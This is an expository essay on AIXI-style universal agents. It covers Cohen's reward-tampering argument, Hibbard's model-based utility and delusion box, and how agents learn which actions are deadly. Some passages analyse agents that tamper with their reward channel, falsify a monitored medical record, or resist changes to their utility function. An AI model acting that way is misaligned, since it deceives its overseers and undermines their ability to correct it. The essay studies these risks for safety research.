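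AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by construction. The third depends on the universal prior. If the shortest program for the proximal model is 20 bits longer than the one for the distal model, the proximal model starts with about a millionth of the distal model's weight. A test that sacrifices one unit of reward is then worthwhile if a positive result would bring over a million units, which an agent with a lifetime of tens of millions of steps could reasonably expect. If the gap were 1,000 bits, no realistic lifetime would justify the test.

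Cohen accepts that the gap can be large. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he gives the example of an agent that has only played chess. "The world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than a story about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess. But an agent that does useful work in the real world needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so adding the proximal hypothesis takes few extra bits. He also expects developers to give many advanced agents a ready-made world model, which would reduce that number further.

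The fourth assumption can fail if the agent cares only about the next few rewards, because any experiment then uses up much of the time it cares about. For example, an agent that cares only about its next five rewards should not bother testing two hypotheses if it thinks one is a billion times likelier than the other. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second assumption. He doubts that developers will make such choices by accident. Deliberately leaning towards optimism, he gave a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent whose developers ignored his argument would violate at least one assumption. This is his personal estimate and doesn't follow from the argument.

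One of the interviewers suggested an easier remedy, holding up the paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. But this message has to reach the agent through some physical channel, such as a button. The proximal model can then fit the new evidence perfectly if it becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button." Cohen thinks that adding many such exceptions might make the proximal model complicated enough to ignore, and that this would be worth investigating.

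Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that trained agents need not pursue reward at all. In much of reinforcement learning, rewards adjust a network's parameters during training, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before them. An interviewer on Hear This Idea compares this to breeding from the dog in each litter that does a trick best. Later dogs may do the trick very well without ever learning that someone was selecting them. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably give up completing its task if it could get reward by doing so.

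Cohen replies that an agent can't do some tasks well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, an agent that plays an endless series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, must learn in the first few rounds what raises the score and then do it. His critics answered that people do this by drawing on general ideas about what counts as success in a game. Cohen considers that the same behaviour described in other words.

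Turner later added a note limiting his claim to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without planning from a model of the world. The discussion post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer Gwern disputes even this narrower claim and holds that a broad range of algorithms do optimise reward. Turner's objection is a good reason not to assume that every trained network behaves like AIXI, but AIXI itself clearly does optimise reward, because its formula ranks possible futures by the sum of their rewards.

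### Learning the model first

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposed a way around the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of the world and then computes its utility from what the model contains, instead of from its percepts. Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs as his mental model represented them, so he had a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

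His agent differs from AIXI in that it settles on a single program. After a history $h$, it chooses the program $q$ that best combines fit and simplicity:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that the program would produce the observations in that history, and $\rho(q)$ is its prior probability, which halves with each extra bit of length. The program may include random events, and it has internal variables whose values make up its state. These give the designer somewhere to attach a value. The agent can't observe the states directly, so it averages over the sequences of states $z$ that could lie behind its history, using the chosen model $q_0$:

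$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

For a training period, a temporary utility function makes the agent explore. It then switches to the one above.

The simpler of Hibbard's two examples amounts to guessing the state of a lamp. A fair coin toss decides whether the lamp is on or off, and it stays that way for four steps until the next toss. The agent sees the lamp through a camera and guesses at each step whether the lamp will be on or off at the next. It can also overwrite the camera's picture with any image, and this ability serves as its delusion box.

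During training, the agent sometimes overwrites the picture for a step or two. When it stops, the picture always returns to what it showed before, unless a toss was due in the meantime. Something other than the picture must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the lamp. The designer had never seen this model when defining utility as 1 if the agent's guess matches "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise. In the learned model, this description fits the lamp.

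If the agent leaves the camera alone, it knows the lamp's next state on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the picture, it loses track of the lamp after the next toss and is right only half the time. An agent whose utility compared its guess with the picture would keep overwriting the picture, since it could make the picture match every guess.

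| Utility compares the guess with | Camera left alone | Camera overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| the picture | 0.875 | 1 |
| the lamp in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent that cares about the lamp has a reason to keep its view clear. Hibbard thinks this holds more generally, because an agent that scores the state of the world needs accurate estimates of that state. He notes an exception for fully predictable worlds, where an agent that has learned the rules gains nothing by continuing to look. He acknowledges that he has two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents.

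### What the designer must still write

Hibbard distinguishes three situations by how much the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows it completely and can build in both the model and the goal. In the physical world, the designer knows something about what the agent will find and can describe it in advance. If the designer knows nothing, a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard adds that using rewards instead doesn't really avoid this problem, because it takes significant knowledge to be sure that a reward signal accurately reflects what the agent should do. Although he defends a fixed utility function, his argument supports the conclusion that Potapov and colleagues reached about unbiased agents.

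For an agent in the physical world, the designer has to supply a description of the things that matter and a procedure for finding them in the learned model. Hibbard's example of a goal is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The description might include Smith's name and address, photographs, recordings and medical data. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching procedure exists. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Several things in the model could also fit the description.

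This last possibility brings back Cohen's ambiguity. A good model of a hospital contains both John Smith's body and his medical record, and the designer's examples of good health will usually fit both. If the procedure picks the record, the agent has an incentive to keep an accurate view of the record while falsifying its contents. Hibbard's method protects the model's accuracy, but it doesn't ensure that the designer's words refer to the right part of the model.

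The agent would have no reason to repair such a mistake. Hibbard proved that his agent never chooses to change its utility function, because it judges every proposed change by its current one. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The agent's world model also has to be right. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair.

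Potapov and Rodionov object to a version of this plan that divides the agent's life into a learning stage and then an acting stage. They argue that the agent can never finish its model, if only because new people with unknown values will be born. *Model-based Utility Functions* allows learning to continue after the switch, but then the match between description and model may change as well. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), makes utility depend on the entire history because the model depends on all of it. A new discovery could therefore change what the agent counts as John Smith's health, even though nobody has edited the goal.

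They also think that designers need not worry much about dangerous plans in an "infant" agent, since it lacks the concepts to form them. This is reassuring only for a while, because an agent that has learned enough to represent a patient's health can probably also represent the monitor that reports it. The agent is therefore likely to learn the concepts needed for a good goal at about the same time as those needed for tampering.

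Evolution faced a similar matching problem. Some of Cohen's critics argue that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death, because each brain learns its concept of death and forms it in a place that can't be predicted from the genes. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen replies that genes clearly do something similar. He argues that people feel sexual attraction before any experience could have taught it to them, so their genes must somehow link motivation to the concept of another person's sex, wherever in the brain it forms. He admits that he doesn't know how. His other example is snakes. Both examples involve things that a person can encounter more than once, unlike death.

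## Can a single agent learn from experience what kills it?

Potapov and colleagues thought that only the evolution of many agents could optimise the two-valued survival function, because a single agent "without some specific prior knowledge" can't predict a state it has never encountered. Survival otherwise looks like about the simplest goal a designer could choose, since nobody has to define happiness or find John Smith in a world model.

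A shrinking bonus for each step of life is enough to express the goal of survival, and an agent that already knew its environment could easily pursue it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that such an agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as no reward is negative and some other action has a positive expected value. This follows because death is worth 0 and the alternative is worth more. So if a universal agent has trouble surviving, the trouble must come from having to learn its environment.

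### What the agent never sees

The claim about the two-valued function can mean several things, and they don't all affect a universal agent equally.

One obstacle is that every label the agent sees is "alive". After a thousand steps it has a thousand identical labels, and the simplest rule that fits them is that the agent always survives. Similarly, if a spam filter were trained only on ordinary mail, the simplest rule that fit its data would be that no mail is spam.

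Even if the designer told the agent exactly what being dead consists of, the agent still wouldn't know which actions lead to death, because its history contains no step from "alive" to "dead".

The function is also flat. A robot walking towards the edge of a roof scores 1 whether it is ten metres, one metre or one centimetre away. A learner that tries small changes in its behaviour and keeps those that raise its score therefore gets no warning, which is why Potapov and colleagues go on to discuss pain.

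The lack of a warning signal near the edge matters less to an agent that plans with a model of the world. If its model includes the fall, the expected number of future steps is lower near the edge, so the agent will stay away. Whether AIXI stays away therefore depends almost entirely on whether its model includes the fall, a step AIXI does not observe.

The 2012 sentence is too strong, because universal agents routinely predict things they have never encountered. An agent that has watched a counter run from 1 to 999 will expect 1000 next, though it has never seen a four-digit number, because the short programs that fit its history continue the count. Death is special because the agent can't find out afterwards that its prediction was wrong.

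### Death as a missing percept

To study this formally, Martin and colleagues needed a definition of death that fits an agent with no body, only a stream of actions and percepts. They found one in a technical oddity of the theory. Let $\nu$ be an environment, $h$ the history so far, $a$ the agent's next action and $e$ a possible next percept. The semimeasure loss is the probability that the environment leaves unassigned:

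$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h,a)$$

If an environment gives a green light with probability 0.5 and a red one with probability 0.3, and allows no other percept, the loss is 0.2.

Such losses come from programs that stop printing. Hutter can't simply remove these programs from AIXI's beliefs, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will keep printing. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop running.

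Martin and colleagues proposed interpreting a semimeasure's loss as the agent's probability of death. If the next percept never comes, the agent's policy has no new history to respond to, so the agent never acts again. The definition is general, because for any sequence of death probabilities, some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

*Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* points out that the agent's hypotheses include programs that produce finitely many percepts and then hang. This answers the objection that AIXI cannot represent its own end.

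A more familiar way to model death is as a trap, a state that the agent can never leave. The environment keeps sending the same "death percept" whatever the agent does. Martin and colleagues proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, this model is equivalent to the one that represents death as missing probability, provided that the death percept carries a reward of 0. They assign the missing probability to an extra percept, which then repeats forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly adds a symbol that receives any missing probability.

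The expected value of a policy is a sum over possible futures, each contributing its rewards times their probability. Futures without the death percept have the same probabilities in both models, and the new futures add only zeros after death. The sum is therefore the same, so the two models give the policy the same value.

AIXI therefore values death at exactly 0, although nobody specified that number (and if all its other rewards were negative, 0 would be the best it could get). It can avoid death without a label or concept for being dead, because a history that ends early collects less reward. This removes most of the worry about labels, but the agent still has to predict which actions end its history.

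### What surviving does to the agent's beliefs

Every risky environment has a safe twin, which behaves just like the original except that it never kills the agent. We construct it by dividing the probability of each possible percept by the sum of these probabilities, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example with a loss of 0.2, the twin gives green with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and red with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

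Now suppose that the agent takes this risk and sees a light. Whether the light is green or red, the twin had given it 1.25 times the probability that the risky environment did. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the risky environment relative to its twin falls to 0.8 of what it was. In general, if $w_\mu$ is the agent's belief in the risky environment $\mu$ and $w_{\text{safe}}$ its belief in the twin, then after $t$ survived steps

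$$\frac{w_\mu(h_t)}{w_{\text{safe}}(h_t)} = \frac{w_\mu}{w_{\text{safe}}} \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - L_\mu(h_{k-1},a_k)\big)$$

where $h_k$ is the history after $k$ steps and the weights without a history are the initial ones. Every factor is at most 1, so the ratio never rises, and it falls each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it. This is the first of the two main theorems. An agent that survives a 20% risk twenty times ends up with a ratio about 87 times smaller than the one it started with.

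The theorem compares the risky environment only with its twin. The agent's belief in the risky environment may still grow for a while as other hypotheses turn out to be wrong, but its belief in the twin grows at least as fast. Only the agent's death could favour the risky environment over the twin, and the agent can't update on that.

AIXI estimates its chance of dying by averaging over all the environments it considers. The second theorem shows that if the true environment is computable, this estimate goes to zero along the path the agent actually takes, even if the true risk stays the same at every step.

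The proof uses a bound due to Solomonoff. When a computable process generates a sequence, the universal mixture's total expected squared error in predicting it is at most $\ln 2$ times the length in bits of the shortest description of the process. A history in which the agent survives looks the same as one generated by the safe twin, so Martin and colleagues apply the bound to the twin instead of the true environment. If the twin takes 100 bits to describe, the total error is at most about 69, so on average AIXI's predictions differ from the twin's by 0.1 or more on at most about 6,900 steps. Because the total is finite, large differences become ever rarer, and since death has probability zero in the twin, AIXI's estimate of that probability must approach zero too.

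The result depends on the universal prior. Agents with other priors over other sets of environments may not converge like this, although the ratio still falls for them if the safe twin is among their hypotheses. The limit also describes an infinite history, and an agent that keeps taking a 20% risk will almost certainly die after finitely many steps.

Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI's estimate goes to zero in a safe environment. An outside observer can therefore learn very little about how dangerous the agent's surroundings are from a low estimate late in its life, because AIXI would reach one whether or not they were safe.

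### The cliff that nobody jumps off

The agent's growing confidence applies only to risks it takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that offers two actions. One is always safe, and the other, like jumping off a cliff, means certain death.

Suppose AIXI gives enough weight to the deadly hypothesis that it never jumps. On the path it follows, the true environment has no semimeasure loss, so every factor in the product above is 1. The environment with a deadly cliff and a similar one with a harmless cliff predict the same percepts along this path, so their relative weights do not change. After a million steps, AIXI is nearly certain that it will go on living, but it still considers the cliff as dangerous as it did at the start. Martin and colleagues describe this as AIXI learning that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

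In this case the agent is right to fear jumping, but it didn't learn that fear from experience. If the cliff had been harmless, the agent would have had the same history and the same beliefs about jumping. Leike and Hutter's bad priors go uncorrected in much the same way.

### An action that kills half the time

Wyeth and Hutter describe a small environment, which they call "perilous", in which these effects are easy to calculate. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the history before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$.

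Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. For action 2, the agent has to be still alive to collect each reward, and the chance of that also halves at every step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

An agent that knows the environment therefore chooses action 1. In the safe twin, where action 2 gives a reward of 2 and never kills the agent, always choosing action 2 would have a value of 2.

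This becomes a learning problem if the agent is unsure which of the two environments it is in. If it assigns probability $b$ to the perilous one, always choosing action 2 is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}b + 2(1-b)$. This equals 1, the value of action 1, when $b$ is 3/4, so the agent prefers action 1 if it is more than 75% sure that it is in the perilous environment.

If the agent starts out 90% sure, action 2 is worth 0.8, so the agent doesn't take it. Trying action 2 once and then returning to action 1 would be worth about 0.83, so that isn't worthwhile either.

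Suppose next that a teacher or a faulty motor makes the agent take action 2 twice, and it survives both times. The odds of danger against safety start at 9 to 1. Each survival halves them, because survival has probability 1/2 in the dangerous environment and 1 in its safe twin. The odds are then 9 to 4, so the agent assigns danger a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. This is below the threshold, so the agent now chooses the lethal action without being forced.

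| Times action 2 was survived | Belief in the danger | Value of always choosing 2 | Preferred action | Chance of surviving this often if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.91 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 69% | 1.08 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 53% | 1.29 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.99 | 2 | 1/1,024 |

(The values in the table count from the agent's current step, and always choosing action 1 is worth 1 in every row.)

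By the last row, the agent has become more than 99% sure that action 2 is harmless, but if the environment is perilous, the action is still as deadly as it was in the first row.

Its calculations are correct, though. Among 1,000 such agents whose worlds match their initial beliefs, 900 are in the perilous environment and 100 in the safe one. After two forced uses of action 2, about 225 of the 900 are alive, as are all of the 100. Of these 325 survivors, 225 (69%) are in danger, so their belief is exactly right on average.

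The same holds for each step. Before the first forced use, the agent gives itself a 55% chance of surviving, in which case its belief in the danger would fall to about 82%. In the other 45% of cases it would die, and an observer who saw this would be 100% sure of the danger. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is 90%, the belief the agent started with. But the agent can't learn from the only outcome that would raise its belief, because it would be dead.

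An agent's first guess therefore matters much more than usual. An agent that starts out 80% sure of the danger never tries action 2. If the world is safe, it gets half the reward it could have had and never finds out. An agent that starts out 70% sure tries action 2 at once. If the world is dangerous, half of these agents die on the first step, and the survivors become more confident that it is safe. In the earlier example with two levers, agents with these different first guesses would soon agree, because a wrong choice led only to a red light.

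### Is the missing probability really a chance of death?

The discussion so far has treated semimeasure loss as death. Wyeth and Hutter question this because they know of no strong arguments that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of dying. A program that hangs may only have failed as a predictor, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. If an agent's good hypothesis makes no predictions beyond some point, the agent has no particular reason to think that it will die then.

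Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating a semimeasure as a credal set, a collection of probability distributions that the agent considers possible. Each distribution divides the missing probability among the possible continuations differently, and the agent has no view on which is right. The agent then needs a rule for choosing under this ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, which values each policy under the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

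The pessimistic value often equals the usual one. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this happens when rewards can be 0 but not negative, because the worst continuation is then an endless row of zeros, which is worth the same as death. They describe the agreement as almost a coincidence.

The perilous environment is an exception, because its only rewards are 1 and 2. The worst that can follow when the predictions run out is a reward of 1 at every step. If an agent always chooses action 2 and the predictions stop at step $t$, it has collected $2 - 2^{2-t}$ by then, and the rewards of 1 that follow add $2^{1-t}$. Averaged over the possible stopping times, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, which is more than action 1 is worth.

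One can also remove the loss by rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one, as in the construction of the safe twin. Solomonoff proposed this normalisation for prediction. Wyeth and Hutter don't regard it as the one right way to redistribute the missing probability, but they leave open that a justified version might exist.

| What the missing probability means | Always choosing 1 | Always choosing 2 | Preferred action |
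|---|---|---|---|
| The agent dies | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| The agent doesn't know what follows and assumes the worst possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Nothing (normalised away) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The same numbers can therefore describe an agent that avoids action 2 or one that seeks it out, depending on how the designer interprets a program that stops producing output. No percept can settle this either, so the designer has to assume an answer. Most descriptions of AIXI do so without comment, by adding up only the rewards received before the output stops.

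The objection is a good one against the claim that AIXI's formula already contains a theory of death, but it does less damage to the argument about learning. Suppose that silence means only ignorance, and that real death is a trap with a reward of 0, built into ordinary programs that never hang. If one of these programs assigns a 20% chance of falling into the trap at some step, an agent that survives the step must still multiply that program's weight by 0.8, relative to an otherwise identical program without the trap. The bias comes from what survivors can observe, however death is represented.

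### Should survivors distrust their own record?

People have a similar problem when they estimate the risk of human extinction. Nobody could find a catastrophe in the geological record that ended their own ancestral line, because they would never have been born. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the way evidence reaches observers limits what they can learn from it. Martin and colleagues use the same term for what happens to AIXI.

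Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the effect makes survivors systematically underestimate such risks. In their simplest model a catastrophe happens with probability $P$, and humanity survives it with probability $Q$. Among worlds that still contain people, the share in which it happened is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

With $P$ = 0.5 and $Q$ = 0.1 this is 1/11, while the true probability, 1/2, is 5.5 times larger. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches 0. They conclude that we should have no confidence in historical records as a guide to events that would certainly have killed everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar point about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, where they looked for an upper bound on the risk that this effect doesn't bias.

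If this is right, the agent in the perilous environment should apply some correction and stay more afraid than Bayes' rule allows. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it shouldn't, because what matters is the evidence one has, not in itself the fact that one couldn't easily have had different evidence. Life's long survival is good evidence that lethal events are rare, just as a thousand tails in a row are good evidence that a coin seldom lands heads.

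Thomas discusses a tempting comparison between human survival and fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. The size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the fish, so catching only large ones shows nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of its holes would be evidence that there are no small ones. Survival resembles this second case, because a long human history is more probable if the risks are low and is therefore evidence that they are.

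He also imagines an observer on Mars, which has no deadly eruptions. She studies Earth's record of supervolcanoes and could have found that one of them had ended all life there. She finds that none did, so she concludes that such eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth who knows the same facts has no reason to disagree with her merely because he lives there.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but not the conclusion. Survivors should expect their record to contain fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, which on its own is a reason to adjust the observed rate upwards. But their survival is also evidence that the rate is low. In his model the two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a reliable estimate if the record is long enough.

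A decision theory example on the forum LessWrong supports him. In *Anthropically blind*, Christopher King describes a coin that either always lands on zero or is fair, with equal probability, and that kills the player when it lands on one. Before each flip, the player forecasts the chance of a one and earns points for accuracy, which go to a friend and so still count if the player dies. After seven zeros, a player who refuses to learn from survival still forecasts 25%, while ordinary updating gives 1/258. King calculates that, before the game begins, the player should commit to forecasting 1/258 in this situation.

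Philosophers had argued about the same question in the case of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds himself alive. Elliott Sober defended the view that the prisoner's survival is no evidence about whether the marksmen meant to miss, because he could not have observed anything else. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) traces this view to a confusion about what to treat as background information when comparing how well two hypotheses predict the evidence. If the prisoner takes for granted that he is alive, he learns nothing further from being alive.

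Thomas and King seem to have the stronger argument, as the 325 survivors illustrate. An agent that kept its belief at 90% after two survivals would be wrong about its own situation more often than one that updated. Even Ćirković and colleagues' general model lowers the expected lethality with each survival. If all lethality rates are equally likely beforehand, surviving $k$ disasters lowers the expected lethality of the next one to $1/(k+2)$, which is one in ten after eight survivals.

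But a correct update does not protect an agent that happens to be in danger. Each of the 225 agents in the perilous environment reasoned correctly and now prefers an action that will kill half of them on the next step. Being right on average across possible worlds does little to help an agent that has to live in one of them. A belief about what is deadly also lacks a safeguard that other kinds of belief have. If the agent wrongly believes that the left lever gives a green light, it will sooner or later see red lights and correct the belief.

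### What was in the prior all along

This leaves the 2012 claim partly right. A single agent does learn from experience which actions have not killed it. If it has taken an action 1,000 times, the hypothesis that the action is fatal 1% of the time has lost weight by a factor of more than 20,000 relative to the hypothesis that it is harmless. Untried actions have not been tested this way, so a long-lived agent can have good reason to be more wary of them than of familiar ones, even if it has never seen anything die.

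How wary AIXI is of death depends on its prior. Potapov and colleagues wrote that an agent needs "specific" prior knowledge to predict its death. Read literally, this is false of AIXI. The universal prior contains no specific knowledge about cliffs, but it gives some weight to every program that stops producing output after the agent jumps off one, so AIXI's estimate of the risk is above zero before its first step.

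But the estimate may be of little use. Suppose that the shortest program in which the cliff is deadly is 20 bits longer than the shortest one in which it is harmless. AIXI then initially assigns a jump about a one-in-a-million chance of killing it, and will jump for any bonus larger than a millionth of the reward it expects from the rest of its life. On another universal machine, the deadly program could be 20 bits shorter. AIXI would then refuse to jump for almost any reward, even if the drop were harmless. Neither version will see any evidence that distinguishes the two programs while it stays at the top.

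## What would let one agent avoid a death it has never met?

Jumping off the cliff would show which program is right, but the agent can't use the answer if the drop kills it. Any trap poses the same problem, and death is the extreme case. A robot at the bottom of a shaft may keep receiving percepts for years, but nothing it learns there will get it out.

### One choice that nothing can undo

Leike and Hutter describe a simple environment in which the agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and the other to "hell", where every reward is 0. We can add a second environment with the two actions swapped.

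The agent has seen nothing before its first action, so it must choose the same way in both worlds. If it goes left with probability $p$, it reaches heaven with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other, so in at least one world its chance is at most 1/2. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that tosses a coin loses 500 rewards on average in each world. An agent that always goes left loses nothing in one world and all 1,000 in the other.

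*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an almost identical pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can avoid every trap. It measures performance by regret, the difference between what the best policy for an environment would earn and what the agent earns. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly than its lifetime, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In a trap, regret grows in proportion to the lifetime, as it does for every algorithm in at least one of the two worlds.

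AIXI does choose, but its prior determines the choice, as it did at the cliff. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that puts 99.9% of its weight on one version of the world. Averaged with these weights, any policy that begins with the right action earns more than 0.999 of the maximum, and any other policy earns less than 0.001. They can also make any given AIXI score badly by averaging with a prior that puts nearly all its weight on a world where that agent's first action leads to hell.

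### The price of trying everything

Theorists have looked for agents that don't depend on their prior in this way, because they explore enough to learn the best behaviour eventually. The usual standard is asymptotic optimality. An agent with policy $\pi$ meets its strong form if, in every computable environment $\nu$ and with probability 1,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the most that any policy could expect after the same history. The weak form requires only that the gap between these two values, averaged over time, goes to zero.

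This standard is lenient because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent in hell meets it, since no policy would do better there. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to meet even this standard will be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous world.

Suppose the agent has tried some risky procedure 20 times and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the 21st attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment fits everything the agent has seen, and the guarantee covers it. In it, the agent would forever fall short of the reward it could have had, so the agent must make a 21st attempt to meet the guarantee. The same reasoning then applies to the 22nd attempt and every one after it.

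If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving an endless series of attempts is zero.

The theorem allows one alternative to destruction, which is that the agent eventually stops meeting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They point out that mental hospitals know that even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves, so an agent in the real world without any such capacity must have lost most of its abilities. (They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program.)

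The proof has three main assumptions. The real environment must be computable, and the guarantee must cover every computable environment, so the result doesn't apply to a designer who can rule some of them out. The real environment must also have no heaven, a course of action whose rewards stay close to the maximum, because the agent could settle there and have no reason to explore further. For weakly optimal agents, opportunities for destruction must keep coming up in a positive share of steps. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even where a heaven exists.

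The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts out 50% sure that the second action will never give 1. Trying that action at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the reward will never come. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, against 0.5 for the first action, so the agent never tries again, even if the reward would have started at step 101.

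One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it likely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something wonderful. He was right not to jump, but an agent with an asymptotic guarantee would have had to jump. An agent without that guarantee has to rely on its prior beliefs unless it gets information from elsewhere.

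### Damage, near misses and other agents' deaths

A designer can supply the missing information directly. Some algorithms start with a list of catastrophic actions or a policy known to be safe, but a universal agent's designer doesn't know the environment well enough to provide either. The designer can instead supply a general rule, such as "whatever damages this body may also end it", which is shorter than either and covers dangers the designer never thought of.

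With this connection, a near miss becomes evidence of danger. Suppose a robot considers three hypotheses about climbing a ladder:

| Hypothesis | Killed | Damaged | Unharmed | Belief before climbing | Belief after being damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly | 10% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Harmless | 0% | 5% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| Damaging but never deadly | 0% | 44% | 56% | 1% | 5% |

The robot climbs the ladder, falls and survives with a bent arm. Its belief that ladders can kill it rises from 10% to 45%, although it has never died on one.

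The hypothesis in the last row matches the deadly one, except that ladders never kill robots, so the fall favours it slightly over the deadly one. The robot becomes more afraid only because it gave this safer hypothesis a low prior probability. The fall taught it that ladders cause damage, but its belief that such damage can lead to death came from the prior.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows that an agent may sometimes detect "close calls", though not the exact risk it ran. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but non-fatal food poisoning. The 2025 paper's model doesn't capture this kind of learning, and the paper leaves it for future work.

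An agent that watches others die can observe the step from "alive" to "dead", which never appears in its own history. Watching others also removes survivorship bias, because a spectator sees both outcomes. But the agent needs a reason to think that it resembles the victim. Suppose a robot thinks a drop has a 10% chance of being deadly, and is 80% sure that the drop affects all robots alike. If it sees another robot smashed at the bottom, its estimate of its own risk rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82%. If it thought the other robot's fate had nothing to do with its own, the estimate would stay at 10%.

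The universal prior probably helps, since describing one physical law for all robots usually takes fewer bits than describing a separate law for each. But the agent must also see other robots destroyed and work out that its own percepts come from a body like theirs.

### Asking for help

With a teacher, an agent can learn to avoid death without seeing anyone die. In Kosoy's setting, the agent has one extra action, which lets an advisor act in its place. The agent then sees what the advisor did and what followed. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every situation it has at least a small, fixed probability of choosing the best action.

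This is enough to solve the heaven and hell problem. The agent delegates its first action, and the advisor goes left. Since the advisor never enters traps, the agent can rule out the world where left leads to hell, and so it learns where hell is without anyone having gone there.

Kosoy's algorithm applies this reasoning repeatedly. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, it delegates the choice to the advisor.

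If the agent looks about $H$ steps ahead, its regret is of order $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $H^{1/4}$. Ignoring constant factors, that means 1,000 lost rewards and 10 delegations for a horizon of 10,000 steps. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With 100 hypotheses, it is about 1,000 times larger and becomes informative only for horizons of about a trillion steps or more. The proof also requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, whereas AIXI has infinitely many hypotheses.

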